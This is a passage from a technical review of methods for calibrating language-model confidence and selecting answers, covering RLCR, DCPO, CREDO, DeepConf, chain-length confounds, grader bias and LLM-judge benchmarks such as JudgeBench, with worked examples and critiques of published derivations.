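One remedy is to include calibration in the reward. RLCR, a method by Damani and colleagues, has the model write a confidence $q$ after its answer and sets the reward to correctness minus $(q-\text{correctness})^2$. It reduces overconfidence but tends to lower accuracy somewhat. Three groups compared it with plain RLVR on Qwen3-8B, each on its own mathematics sets, and found it 0.6 to 2.4 percentage points less accurate.

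Ma, Wen and colleagues derive a reason for such losses. For a single question, let $R(y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ is right and 0 otherwise, and let $\phi(y)$ be the confidence attached to it. The model's accuracy on the question is $a=\mathbb{E}[R]$ and its mean confidence is $c=\mathbb{E}[\phi]$, both averaged over the answers it might sample. The calibration loss $\ell(c,a)$ penalises the difference between $c$ and $a$.

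The first step is to find how each average responds to a change in the model's parameters. With $g(y)=\nabla\log\pi(y)$, the direction that makes answer $y$ more probable,

$$\nabla a=\mathbb{E}\big[(R-a)\,g\big],\qquad \nabla c=\mathbb{E}\big[(\phi-c)\,g\big]$$

Accuracy rises when the model gives right answers more often, and mean confidence $c$ rises when it gives confident answers more often. If the model is overconfident, the loss $\ell$ increases with $c$, so the calibration step moves along $-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\nabla c$ and makes confident answers less common.

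The last step compares the two directions through their inner product, measured in a metric based on how much a parameter change alters the model's outputs. For a model flexible enough to adjust each answer's probability separately, it comes to

$$\Big\langle \nabla a,\; -\tfrac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\nabla c\Big\rangle=-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\text{Cov}(R,\phi)$$

If right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, the covariance is positive and the inner product is negative, so the two objectives conflict. Discouraging confident answers then lowers accuracy, because those answers are right more often than others.

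The algebra leaves something out, though. The loss depends on accuracy as well as on confidence, and accuracy also changes when the parameters do. With the squared loss $(c-a)^2$ and both effects included, the inner product becomes

$$2(c-a)\big[\text{Var}(R)-\text{Cov}(R,\phi)\big]$$

Since $\phi$ lies between 0 and 1, the covariance can't exceed the variance, so this expression is never negative for an overconfident model. Suppose half the answers are right, and the model's confidence is 0.95 on the right ones and 0.85 on the wrong ones. The published formula gives −0.02, and the full one gives +0.18. An overconfident model can improve its calibration by getting more questions right, but the published derivation leaves this out because it treats accuracy as fixed.

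The derivation also treats the confidence of a given answer as fixed, but training changes token probabilities directly. The derivation is therefore a good argument against lowering confidence by making confident answers rarer, but it doesn't show that accuracy and calibration conflict in general.

### Training a separate confidence output

Ma, Wen and colleagues propose a remedy, called DCPO, that doesn't depend on the derivation being complete. The model writes its solution, then a marker, then a confidence between 0 and 1. The solution tokens are rewarded only for correctness, and the confidence tokens only for how close the confidence is to a target. The target is halfway between the answer's own correctness (1 or 0) and the share of right answers in its group. If two answers out of eight are right, the target is 0.625 for the right ones and 0.125 for the wrong ones.

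On the five mathematics sets, DCPO reached an accuracy of 60.8% with an ECE of 0.128. The GRPO model, when prompted to write a confidence, reached an accuracy of 57.4% with an ECE of 0.372. When the researchers trained the solution and the confidence together, DCPO's accuracy fell to 57.3% and its ECE rose to 0.258, so training them separately seems to matter.

The reward is flawed because it is the negative of the absolute distance from the target, which makes the best report the median of the possible targets rather than their mean. If a model can't tell which two of its eight answers are right, its best report is 0.125, although 25% of them are right. If six of the eight are right, its best report is 0.875. The reward therefore encourages confidence that is too low when most answers are wrong and too high when most are right. The paper's proof that the optimal confidence equals the accuracy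 assumes a different kind of loss.

A later re-run was less favourable to DCPO. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model with DCPO and with plain GRPO on three random seeds, then tested it on seven mathematics sets. DCPO's ECE was 0.217 and GRPO's was 0.199, with a standard error of 0.027 on the GRPO figure. DCPO ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.848 against GRPO's 0.775.

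They blame the written number, because models that write their confidence use only a handful of values, which leaves many right and wrong answers tied. They averaged all the digits the model could have written, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using only the digit it wrote. This raised the GRPO model's AUROC from 0.775 to 0.864 without retraining.

Their own method, CREDO, doesn't use a written number. It reserves two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and defines the confidence from the model's raw scores $z$ for the two:

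$$c=\sigma(z_{\text{high}}-z_{\text{low}})$$

Because $c$ is a smooth function of the parameters, ordinary regression can train it, using squared error and the same half-and-half target as DCPO. (CREDO also gives answers with a surprising outcome more weight in training.) It offers hundreds of possible cutoffs for deciding which answers to keep, compared with about 20 for the written numbers. With one random seed, the results on mathematics were:

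| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, written number | 71.7% | 0.174 | 0.820 |
| GRPO with an added classifier | 70.2% | 0.106 | 0.902 |
| CREDO | 75.3% | 0.094 | 0.933 |

The added classifier is a small output layer trained to predict whether the answer is right. It achieves most of CREDO's gain in calibration and ranking, so much of the benefit seems to come from training on correctness labels and having a dedicated output for the prediction.

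All of these tests use questions similar to the training data. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, looked further afield. Their method has the model write two confidences, one in its reasoning and one in its answer. The reward starts from RLCR's and subtracts a penalty for confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer, and another for disagreement between the two confidences when the answer is right. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and then tested it on mathematics and on six other sets of reasoning and factual questions:

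| Confidence signal | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, other sets | Brier, mathematics | Brier, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities after RLVR | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Separate estimator trained after RLVR | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| RLCR | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| RL-ARC | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

On the other sets, the token probabilities were no better than chance at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. Assigning 50% to every answer gives a Brier score of 0.25, and only RL-ARC did better, by a small margin. With an older base model, Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC did slightly worse than that baseline, with a Brier score of 0.26 and an AUROC of 0.54. Trained confidence outputs work well on familiar material and keep some of their value elsewhere, but these results suggest that they need to be tested on each new kind of question before anyone relies on them.

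### Probabilities over the whole solution

Lee and Lee's comparison uses the probabilities of the tokens in the final prediction, which may be the wrong tokens to look at. Once a solution reaches "6 × 7 = 42, so the total is", the next token is almost certain to be 42, whether or not multiplying was correct. Any uncertainty about whether to multiply would have appeared in the probabilities of earlier tokens.

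Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, compared the mean token probability over the whole solution with the mean over the answer tokens, using five open models and three sets of arithmetic word problems. The whole-solution mean had a lower ECE in all 15 combinations of model and set. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, its ECE was 0.053, compared with 0.166 for the answer tokens. They also plotted the running average of the token probabilities as solutions progressed. The averages for right and wrong solutions began alike and gradually separated, which suggests that many small differences add up to a usable signal. These results are evidence that token probabilities, which a model already computes as it generates a solution, contain information about correctness.

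The low calibration errors are less impressive than they look. Llama-3.2-3B's results for the whole-solution mean were:

| Question set | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 0.820 | 0.068 | 0.888 |
| GSM8K | 0.775 | 0.124 | 0.899 |
| GSMHard | 0.258 | 0.636 | 0.894 |

If a score is too high in every bin, its mean equals accuracy plus ECE. These figures are consistent with a mean confidence of about 0.89 whether the model gets 82% or 26% of the questions right. If so, the score looks well calibrated on SVAMP mainly because the model's accuracy there happens to be near 0.89. DeepSeek-R1-8B shows the same pattern, with a mean confidence of about 0.90.

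Ma, Schell and colleagues also tried a signal that measures how much the model's predictions vary when random parts of the network are switched off. On GSMHard, it lowered Llama-3.2-3B's ECE to 0.078. But the signal's scale depends on how much of the network is off. On a tuning sample from GSM8K, switching off 15% instead of 10% raised the ECE from 0.119 to 0.552. Someone has to choose that percentage for each model and dataset using labelled examples.

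### Rescaling the score afterwards

With labelled examples, a simpler option is to keep the score and correct its values. Platt scaling replaces the score with $\sigma(\alpha z+\beta)$, where $z$ is the log-odds of the original score and the slope $\alpha$ and shift $\beta$ are fitted to the labelled examples. Isotonic regression can fit any non-decreasing step function. Both methods can be very effective. For Llama-3.2-3B on GSMHard, isotonic regression cut the ECE of the answer-token mean from 0.725 to 0.027, and for Llama-3.1-8B as few as 50 labelled examples brought substantial improvements.

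But a low ECE after rescaling can mean very little. On SVAMP, Ma, Schell and colleagues fitted a Platt curve to DeepSeek-R1-8B's P(True), the probability that the model gives to its own answer being true, which lowered the ECE from 0.241 to 0.013. The curve had a slope of 0.022 and a shift of 0.83, so it maps an original score of 0.5 to 0.70 and one of 0.9999 to 0.74. The rescaled score is very well calibrated because it is close to the model's overall accuracy, 73%, for every answer.

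Rescaling can also fail on new data. An isotonic curve fitted to Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K lowered the ECE of the answer-token mean on GSMHard by 0.21, but the ECE was still about 0.41. An isotonic curve fitted to the same model on GSMHard raised the ECE on GSM8K by 0.19. The worst case was a Platt curve fitted to Qwen3-4B and applied to Llama-3.1-8B, both on GSM8K, which raised the ECE by 0.66, to about 0.82. Qwen's answer tokens had probabilities of almost exactly 1, so its curve was presumably uninformative about the lower values that Llama produces.

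Someone without an answer key for new questions can label 50 past questions and assume the new ones are similar in kind and difficulty, but checking that assumption requires more labels.

Even a perfect rescaling can't improve the ranking, so the highest-scoring of 64 answers stays the same. Isotonic regression can lose information because its flat steps turn different scores into ties. A Platt curve changes the order only if its slope is negative, which reverses it, as happened with Qwen3-4B's P(True) on SVAMP (slope −0.30). Rescaling can matter when votes are weighted by confidence, because the result then depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order.

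### The same curve with different choices

A calibration curve groups answers by their scores and ignores which question each answer belongs to. Two signals can therefore have identical curves on the same answers and differ in how well they choose. Suppose a model gives four answers to each of two questions, and signals X and Y score them as follows:

| Question | Answer | Signal X | Signal Y |
|---|---|---|---|
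| 1 | right | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | right | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | right | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | wrong | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | right | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | wrong | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | wrong | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | wrong | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For both signals, three of the four answers scored 0.75 are right, and one of the four scored 0.25 is right. Both have an ECE of 0 and a pooled AUROC of 0.75. Signal X gives every answer to a question the same score, so choosing the highest-scoring answer means picking at random, which is right half the time on average. Choosing by signal Y, with ties broken at random, is right every time on question 1 and half the time on question 2, or 75% overall.

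One DCPO experiment comes close to signal X. Ma, Wen and colleagues trained a version whose confidence target was only the share of correct answers in each group. Every answer in a group had the same target, so the confidence reward did not train the model to distinguish between them. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition, this version still had an AUROC of 0.852, compared with 0.736 for the GRPO model's token probabilities. Confidence that tracks only problem difficulty can produce an AUROC this high.

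## Whether token confidence can pick the right answer to one question

A confidence score that only tracks a question's difficulty can't help someone choose among 64 answers to that question. Fu and colleagues claim that token probabilities contain more information than difficulty, and that discarding a model's least confident answers makes a vote among the rest more accurate. They report large gains for their method, DeepConf. Two 2026 audits have since measured how well such scores rank answers to a single question.

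### How DeepConf works

A chain is a model's written-out reasoning together with its final answer. DeepConf uses self-certainty, which is high when one token has nearly all the probability, as the confidence $C_i$ of each token $i$ in the chain. Computed from the top two tokens, for example, it is 0.69 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and 2.31 for 0.99 and 0.01. DeepConf then averages the confidence over a sliding window of $w=2{,}048$ tokens and keeps the lowest average:

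$$s=\min_{t}\;\frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=t-w+1}^{t}C_i$$

In support of taking the minimum, Fu and colleagues observe that confidence drops sharply around words such as "wait" and "think again", and they argue that these drops lead to later errors.

DeepConf can use the score in two ways. Offline, it finishes every chain, keeps the highest-scoring 10% (or, more cautiously, 90%), and takes a vote weighted by confidence. Online, it finishes 16 chains, sets a threshold that the top 10% of them pass, and stops any later chain as soon as a window scores below the threshold. It also stops sampling once one answer has 95% of the vote weight.

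The headline result is 99.9% accuracy on AIME 2025 with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, compared with 97.0% for a majority vote among the same 512 chains. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the gain is about one problem. The 99.9% comes from scoring the last 2,048 tokens of finished chains. The abstract also reports a token saving of 84.7%, but that comes from the online version of the method, which reached 97.9% accuracy.

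Keeping only the 10% of chains whose least confident window scored highest raised average accuracy from 83.0% to 84.4% across 23 combinations of model and benchmark. Using the score only to weight the votes left accuracy at 83.0%, so the gain came from discarding chains. The gain depended heavily on the model. On four competition mathematics sets, DeepSeek-8B gained 5.3 percentage points on average, while GPT-OSS-20B lost 0.2. Accuracy rose in 12 of the 20 mathematics combinations and fell in the other eight, by as much as 4.7 points. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to problems on which the model is confident in a wrong answer.

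Much of the token saving doesn't depend on confidence either. It comes from stopping the sampling once the answers agree, which ordinary majority voting can also do. With Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, majority voting used 200 million tokens. Stopping low-confidence chains cut this to 140 million, and stopping on agreement cut it to 66 million.

### Ranking answers to the same question

A weighted vote is a poor test of whether a score ranks answers well. Zhou and colleagues give an example with five chains, four of which reach the same wrong answer. If the right chain scores 2 and each wrong chain scores 1, the ranking is perfect, but the wrong answer still wins the vote by 4 to 2. If one of the wrong chains scored 2 instead and the other four chains scored 1, the ranking would be bad, but the same answer would win.

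They therefore measured the ranking directly. Five models each wrote 512 chains for each of 258 questions from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond. The researchers scored every chain on four measures, each averaged over the chain's tokens. The log-probability of the top token and an entropy computed over the top 20 depend mainly on the most likely tokens. The other two measures, self-certainty and the logit gap, are also sensitive to unlikely tokens. The logit gap is the log-probability of the top token minus that of the twentieth.

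| Model | Logit gap, same question (AUROC) | Top-token log-probability, same question (AUROC) | Logit gap, between questions (C-Index) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.674 | 0.493 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.647 | 0.501 | 0.758 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.656 | 0.667 | 0.776 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 0.568 | 0.471 | 0.732 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.529 | 0.508 | 0.668 |
| Average | 0.615 | 0.528 | 0.740 |

Self-certainty did about as well as the logit gap, and entropy about as well as the top-token log-probability. The better measures ranked a right answer above a wrong one in roughly 61 or 62 of 100 pairs. The top-token log-probability, the closest of the four to an ordinary mean log-probability, was close to chance or slightly worse for every model except Gemma 4-E4B. All four measures were near chance for GPT-OSS-20B, which is consistent with its lack of gain from DeepConf.

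In all 60 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the four measures were better at telling easy questions from hard ones than at telling right from wrong answers to the same question. Part of that lead comes from questions a model always or never gets right. Counting only questions with at least one right and one wrong answer lowered the logit gap's average C-Index from 0.740 to 0.666, and the 95% interval for its lead over the same-question AUROC ran from −0.007 to 0.112, which includes zero. There is therefore stronger evidence that confidence ranks answers to one question weakly than that it ranks questions much better.

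### Digits, symbols and word endings

The ranking may be weak partly because a token's confidence depends on its type. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the average logit gap was 14.6 for tokens containing words, 18.5 for punctuation and formatting, 19.6 for mathematical symbols and 23.1 for digits. At those averages, changing a tenth of a chain's tokens from words to digits would raise its mean score by about 0.85, whether or not the answer was right.

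The same thing happens inside words. If a tokenizer splits "hypotenuse" into "hypoten" and "use", the first piece determines the word and the second only completes it. In two-piece words, the average logit gap was 15.1 for the first piece and 21.4 for the second. A text with many long words can therefore look confident for reasons unrelated to its argument.

Correcting for token type helps very little. Dropping the later pieces of words and numbers raised the average same-question AUROC by at most 0.003 on any of the four measures, and leaving out digits raised it by at most 0.008. Giving words, punctuation, symbols and digits equal weight improved the logit gap's ranking for four of the five models, but the largest gain was 0.023. Token type affects the score but doesn't seem to be the main reason the score ranks answers poorly.

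### Chain length

Length is a more serious problem, at least for DeepConf's score. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, sampled 16 chains for each of 500 problems, 200 from MATH-500 and 300 from GSM8K. The model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The same-question AUROCs were:

| Score | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
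| DeepConf's lowest window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Length alone, shortest chain first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf's lowest window, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

To remove the effect of length, Mallappa subtracted each problem's average from both the score and the logarithm of the length, fitted one line predicting the score from the length, and ranked the chains by their residuals. The residuals ranked answers no better than chance, so for these chains one could have ignored the probabilities and preferred the shortest answers.

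Much of this follows from taking the minimum. Suppose two chains are equally confident on average, but one is long enough for a single window and the other for three. If the three window averages vary independently, the lowest will on average be about 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, so the longer chain tends to score lower just because it has more windows.

How much this matters depends on how quickly confidence varies. In real chains, confidence drifts slowly and stays low for long stretches, which averaging over 2,048 tokens doesn't smooth out. If confidence varied independently from token to token, that averaging would shrink the variation by a factor of $\sqrt{2048}\approx 45$, and all windows would look nearly the same.

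Mallappa checked this inside individual chains, where differences between right and wrong answers can't affect the result. Extending the scored part of a MATH-500 chain from its first 2,048 tokens to its first 6,144 lowered the confidence of its lowest window by 0.74 on average. Shuffling the chain's token confidences, which keeps the values but destroys the slow drift, reduced the fall to 0.15. In artificial signals with the same drift but otherwise random timing, the minimum fell by 1.10, so drift alone is enough to produce the whole effect. Among correct MATH-500 chains, the rank correlation with length was −0.50 for the lowest window's confidence and −0.08 for mean confidence.

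This explanation doesn't fully apply to GSM8K. Three quarters of the answered chains were shorter than one window, so DeepConf's score was their mean confidence. Mean confidence also fell with length on GSM8K, for some other reason. Harder problems might lead a model to write more, with lower confidence in each token, in which case subtracting the effect of length also removes a real sign that the answer may be wrong. The results show that confidence added nothing beyond length on these problems, but not that confidence is unrelated to correctness.

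The audit found some evidence that hesitation is related to correctness. Confidence fell by more than one standard deviation at words like "wait" and recovered within about 50 tokens. The dip had the same shape in right and wrong chains, but wrong chains had slightly more of these words: 6.7 per thousand tokens against 5.8 on MATH-500, and 7.7 against 6.9 on GSM8K. Confidence also varied more rapidly from token to token in wrong chains. A detector trained on such patterns had an AUROC of 0.601 on GSM8K after the effect of length was removed, but only 0.509 on MATH-500.

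These experiments are small. Only 31 of the MATH-500 problems had both right and wrong answers, so the interval around 0.486 runs from 0.372 to 0.607, and a modest signal is still possible. GSM8K had 96 such problems, and its interval runs from 0.463 to 0.575. On MATH-500, majority voting got 92.0% of the problems right and at least one of the 16 chains was right on 92.5%, so even a perfect signal would have gained only one problem in 200. On GSM8K, a perfect signal would have raised accuracy from majority voting's 91.0% to 98.0%, but no score improved the vote consistently.

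Mallappa acknowledges that DeepConf's gains come from much larger models and harder problems, where length may matter less. A vote among the shortest 10% of chains would settle how much length matters for those models. Zhou and colleagues don't adjust their same-question AUROCs for length either, although they average confidence over the chain and so avoid the effect of taking the minimum.

### Labels with the same bias

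Length can also distort the AUROC, because the correctness labels used to compute it often come from an automatic grader. If length biases both the grader and the score, they will match each other more closely than either matches the truth.

Suppose there are 50 short answers and 50 long ones, and half of each are right. The first signal gives every short answer a high score and every long answer a low one, so its true AUROC is 0.5. The second signal ignores length and has a true AUROC of 0.62. Now suppose the grader wrongly fails 10 of the 25 right long answers, perhaps because the extra words reduce their overlap with a reference answer. The labels then look like this:

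| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled right | 25 | 15 |
| Labelled wrong | 25 | 35 |

There are 40 × 60 = 2,400 pairs of one answer labelled right and one labelled wrong. The first signal ranks the answer labelled right higher in 25 × 35 = 875 of them and ties in 25 × 25 + 15 × 35 = 1,150, which gives a measured AUROC of 0.604. A sixth of the answers labelled wrong are really right, and the second signal can't separate these from the answers labelled right. Its measured AUROC is therefore $\frac{5}{6}(0.62)+\frac{1}{6}(0.5)=0.600$, slightly below that of the first signal, which is useless.

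Collecting more answers wouldn't fix this, because the error is systematic. The error could also go the other way, since a grader that wrongly fails short answers would push the first signal below 0.5. The risk is greatest for free-form text, where graders can't simply compare two numbers and confidence scores often depend on length, as Vashurin and colleagues found for translation.

A token limit can create the same bias in mathematics. In Mallappa's experiment, 17.7% of the MATH-500 chains reached the 8,192-token limit without giving an answer. Mallappa counted these chains as wrong in the accuracy figures but left them out of the AUROC, because including them would have raised the AUROC of any score that detects long chains.

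### What the first and last tokens reveal

A signal can help pick the right answer to one question only if it differs between attempts, and attempts differ very little at the start of a chain. Zhou and colleagues computed the logit gap over only the first 1,000 tokens and got an average same-question AUROC of 0.500, no better than chance. Over those same tokens, the gap ranked questions by difficulty nearly as well as it did over whole chains, with a C-Index of 0.723 compared with 0.740. Fu and colleagues similarly found that average accuracy fell from 83.0% to 81.9% when they kept only the 10% of chains with the most confident openings.

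Token confidence is a better signal when measured on later tokens. The same-question AUROC was 0.626 for the last 1,000 tokens, 0.633 for the final-answer tokens, and 0.651 for the last 5% of the chain. Even the highest is modest, and results varied widely between models.

Bulut tested how much early signals improve predictions of success over a baseline that doesn't use them. The baseline used a problem's difficulty level, topic and simple text features, as well as which of two small models was answering. A fuller version added 15 measurements from the first 512 tokens, including entropy and the improbability of the chosen tokens. On held-out problems, the baseline had an AUROC of 0.83 and the fuller version 0.85, with a 95% interval for the difference from −0.054 to 0.167. Bulut had fixed the analysis in advance, which makes a lucky or selective result less likely. But there were only 17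 test problems, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate benefit.

A larger analysis in the same paper shows that pooling answers to different problems can make an early signal look much better than it is. It reconstructs a published method that predicts success from a model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it computes its token probabilities. After four tokens, the prediction had an AUROC of 0.849 on the pooled answers, but 0.496 (interval 0.466 to 0.527), about chance, among answers to the same problem. Predicting each answer's success from the share of other attempts at the same problem that were right would have given a pooled AUROC of 0.981.

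In a follow-up, Bulut trained a separate predictor for each of the 22 problems with enough wrong answers, and found a strong early signal in three. In two of those, the wrong chains were four to six times shorter than the right ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning. A rule that prefers short chains would have picked wrong answers on those two problems.

### Weak signals in a vote

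Choosing the single most confident answer is the plainest use of a same-question signal, and it did badly. When Zhou and colleagues took the chain with the highest self-certainty out of 256, accuracy was 73.85%, compared with 78.71% for a majority vote. They also re-tested DeepConf on the same questions and models:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens, relative to 256 chains |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, 256 chains | 78.71% | 1.000 |
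| Majority vote, 32 chains | 78.27% | 0.125 |
| Most confident of 256 chains | 73.85% | 1.000 |
| DeepConf offline, lowest tenth of windows, top 10% kept | 77.51% | 1.000 |
| DeepConf offline, last 2,048 tokens, top 10% kept | 79.29% | 1.000 |
| DeepConf online, threshold from top 10% | 76.89% | 0.176 |
| TACS | 79.54% | 0.176 |

Scoring chains by their last 2,048 tokens still improved the vote a little, but scoring them by their least confident windows made it worse. Online DeepConf did worse than a plain vote among 32 chains and used more tokens. Stopping low-confidence chains early also did worse in Mallappa's simulations. On MATH-500, with half the full compute, the best stopping rule got 88.4%, while sampling fewer chains got 90.0%.

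TACS is Zhou and colleagues' own method, and its result is the best evidence that token confidence can help choose an answer. It samples chains until 32 of them have a mean logit gap above a set threshold over their first 1,000 tokens, or until it has sampled 256. Harder questions therefore usually get more chains. It then ranks the chains by the logit gap of their last 500 tokens and weights each chain's vote by its rank, so the least confident chain gets a weight of 1, the next gets 2, and so on.

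A weak ranking can help in such a vote because it only has to change the result when the vote is close. Suppose 100 chains each give one of two answers and the AUROC is 0.62. If 45 chains are right, their ranks add up to about 2,570 on average, against 2,480 for the 55 wrong chains, so the right answer wins despite having fewer chains. If only 44 are right, it narrowly loses. Picking only the most confident chain ignores the agreement among the other 99.

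Compared with a plain vote among 256 chains, TACS raised accuracy from 78.71% to 79.54% and used 82.4% fewer tokens, but only part of that saving came from using confidence. A plain vote among 32 chains used 87.5% fewer tokens and lost only 0.44 points, so most of the 256 chains added little. Choosing the number of chains by early confidence, still with a plain vote, got 78.44%, a gain of 0.17 points over the fixed 32 chains for about 40% more tokens. Weighting the votes by late-token confidence added another 1.10 points. It also added about one point to the vote among all 256 chains, where accuracy rose for every model except GPT-OSS-20B. The comparison lacks a weighted vote among a fixed 32 chains, which would use fewer tokens than TACS and might be nearly as accurate.

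## LLM judges tested against known answers

Unlike token confidence, an LLM judge takes an answer's reasoning into account, so in principle it can find the step that went wrong. The most direct test of whether this helps in choosing among several answers to the same question is to show the judge a right answer and a wrong one and see which it picks.

### Choosing between a right and a wrong answer

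Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, ran this test on reference-free judges. They took questions with known answers from college-level exams, logic puzzles, mathematics competitions and programming contests, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer each one several times. They kept only the questions that GPT-4o sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and paired a right answer with a wrong one, producing 350 pairs.

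One model wrote both answers, so a judge can't tell them apart by the writing habits of different models or favour its own answer over another model's. The selection deliberately makes the test hard and keeps only questions where the choice of answer matters.

Each judge compared every pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped. In the first row of the table, the judge simply named the better answer. In the other rows, it wrote its own solution before comparing the two answers.

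| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 44.2% | 48.0% | 66.1% | 61.9% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 54.1% | 75.0% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3% | 66.3% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1% | 82.7% | 80.4% | 92.9% | 73.1% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% | 80.9% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o with the plain prompt did no better than random guessing, which they put at 50%. That conclusion is too harsh, because a judge gets credit for a pair only if it picks the right answer in both orders, or picks it once and calls a tie once. A judge that flips a coin each time will pick the right answer in both orders on only 25% of the pairs, and one that always picks the first answer will score zero. GPT-4o got credit for 51% of the pairs. The other 49% includes pairs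 on which its two verdicts conflicted as well as pairs it got wrong both times. Leaving ties aside, its individual verdicts could have been right anywhere from 51% to 75% of the time.

The rule may also explain why several models trained specifically as judges scored between 13% and 40%. It puts judges at a disadvantage against reward models, because a reward model scores each answer separately. The order of the answers can't change its choice, and it would score 50% by guessing. The five reward models in the comparison scored between 59% and 64%, so their lead over GPT-4o is smaller than it seems.

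GPT-4o was still a poor judge of these pairs, and the reasoning models were much better. o3-mini's score rose from 70.6% at low effort to 76.6% at medium and 80.9% at high, so a judge without a reference answer does better when it reasons longer. Most of the gain came from reasoning and coding questions. On knowledge questions, the score rose by less than five points, and o3-mini still failed on almost a third of those pairs at high effort. Longer reasoning can help a model find a faulty deduction but can't supply a fact it never learned. All the models in the table date from 2024 or early 2025 and have since been superseded, so these scores don't show the limit of what judges can do.

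Judging its own answers can be harder for a model than judging another model's. When Tan and colleagues built 270 more pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude scored 44.8% as a judge, compared with 64.3% on pairs from GPT-4o's answers. GPT-4o scored slightly higher on its own pairs (56.6%) than on Claude's (53.9%), perhaps because Claude's mistakes were harder to spot. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* also advises against using strong reasoning models to check their own work. It found that the training that makes them better at solving problems adds little to what they gain from self-checking, and it recommends a verifier that "thinks differently" from the solver.

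### Judging compared with solving

A judge without a reference answer may do little more than solve the problem itself and prefer whichever answer agrees with its own. To see how closely judging ability matches solving ability, Tan and colleagues had four models solve the questions used in the answer pairs. The table compares their solving accuracy with their judging scores.

| Model | Mathematics, solving | Mathematics, judging | Coding, solving | Coding, judging | All, solving | All, judging |
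|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% | 54.6% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% | 64.6% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63.3% | 69.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 57.7% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% | 40.3% | 47.1% |

The overall figures are close for all four models, which fits the idea that judges solve the question and compare answers. If GPT-4o works this way, it picks the right answer on the 54.6% of questions it solves. On the rest, the result depends on whether its own wrong solution matches the wrong answer in the pair. GPT-4o would score 54.6% if the two always matched, and 77% if they never matched and it then stuck with a random guess. Its actual score of 56.6% is near the bottom of this range, as expected if a judge tends to repeat the answerer's mistakes. Contradicting itself when the order changes would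 also lower the score.

The similarity does not hold within individual subjects. All four models were better at judging mathematics than at solving it, and worse at judging code than at writing it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a working program for 88% of the coding problems but picked the working program out of two for only 64%. The gap is striking because guessing would get some pairs right but would almost never produce a working program. One possible reason is that a program can fail on a single unusual input, and a judge that only reads the code has to think of that input. The sizes of these gaps are uncertain because there were only 42 coding pairs and 56 mathematics pairs.

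*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, reports that models were frequently less accurate at checking solutions than at solving the same problems. It found this across several benchmarks and model families, for multiple-choice reasoning, programming and problems with many steps. The models accepted correct solutions more reliably than they rejected incorrect ones, and they missed small errors placed in otherwise correct solutions. Giving the models explicit criteria helped.

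This kind of comparison can mislead, because a judge that accepts every answer a model gives is right exactly as often as the model is. A model that checks its own answers less accurately than it solves problems would therefore be a more accurate judge if it approved them all. Its verdicts can still contain some information about which answers are correct, as the next example shows.

### The tendency to accept

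Suppose a judge accepts 85% of correct answers and 65% of incorrect ones, so its true positive rate is 85% and its true negative rate only 35%. It judges 2,000 answers by a strong model that is right 75% of the time, and then 2,000 answers to harder questions, on which the model is right 35% of the time:

| | 75% of answers right | 35% of answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 1,275 | 595 |
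| Wrong answers accepted | 325 | 845 |
| Right answers rejected | 225 | 105 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 175 | 455 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 79.7% | 41.3% |
| Share of rejected answers that are right | 56.3% | 18.8% |
| Overall accuracy of the judge | 72.5% | 52.5% |

The same judge, with the same two rates, gives an acceptance that is right four times out of five on the first set and two times out of five on the second. If $\pi$ is the share of answers that are right, $t$ the true positive rate and $n$ the true negative rate, the general formula is

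$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)(1-n)}$$

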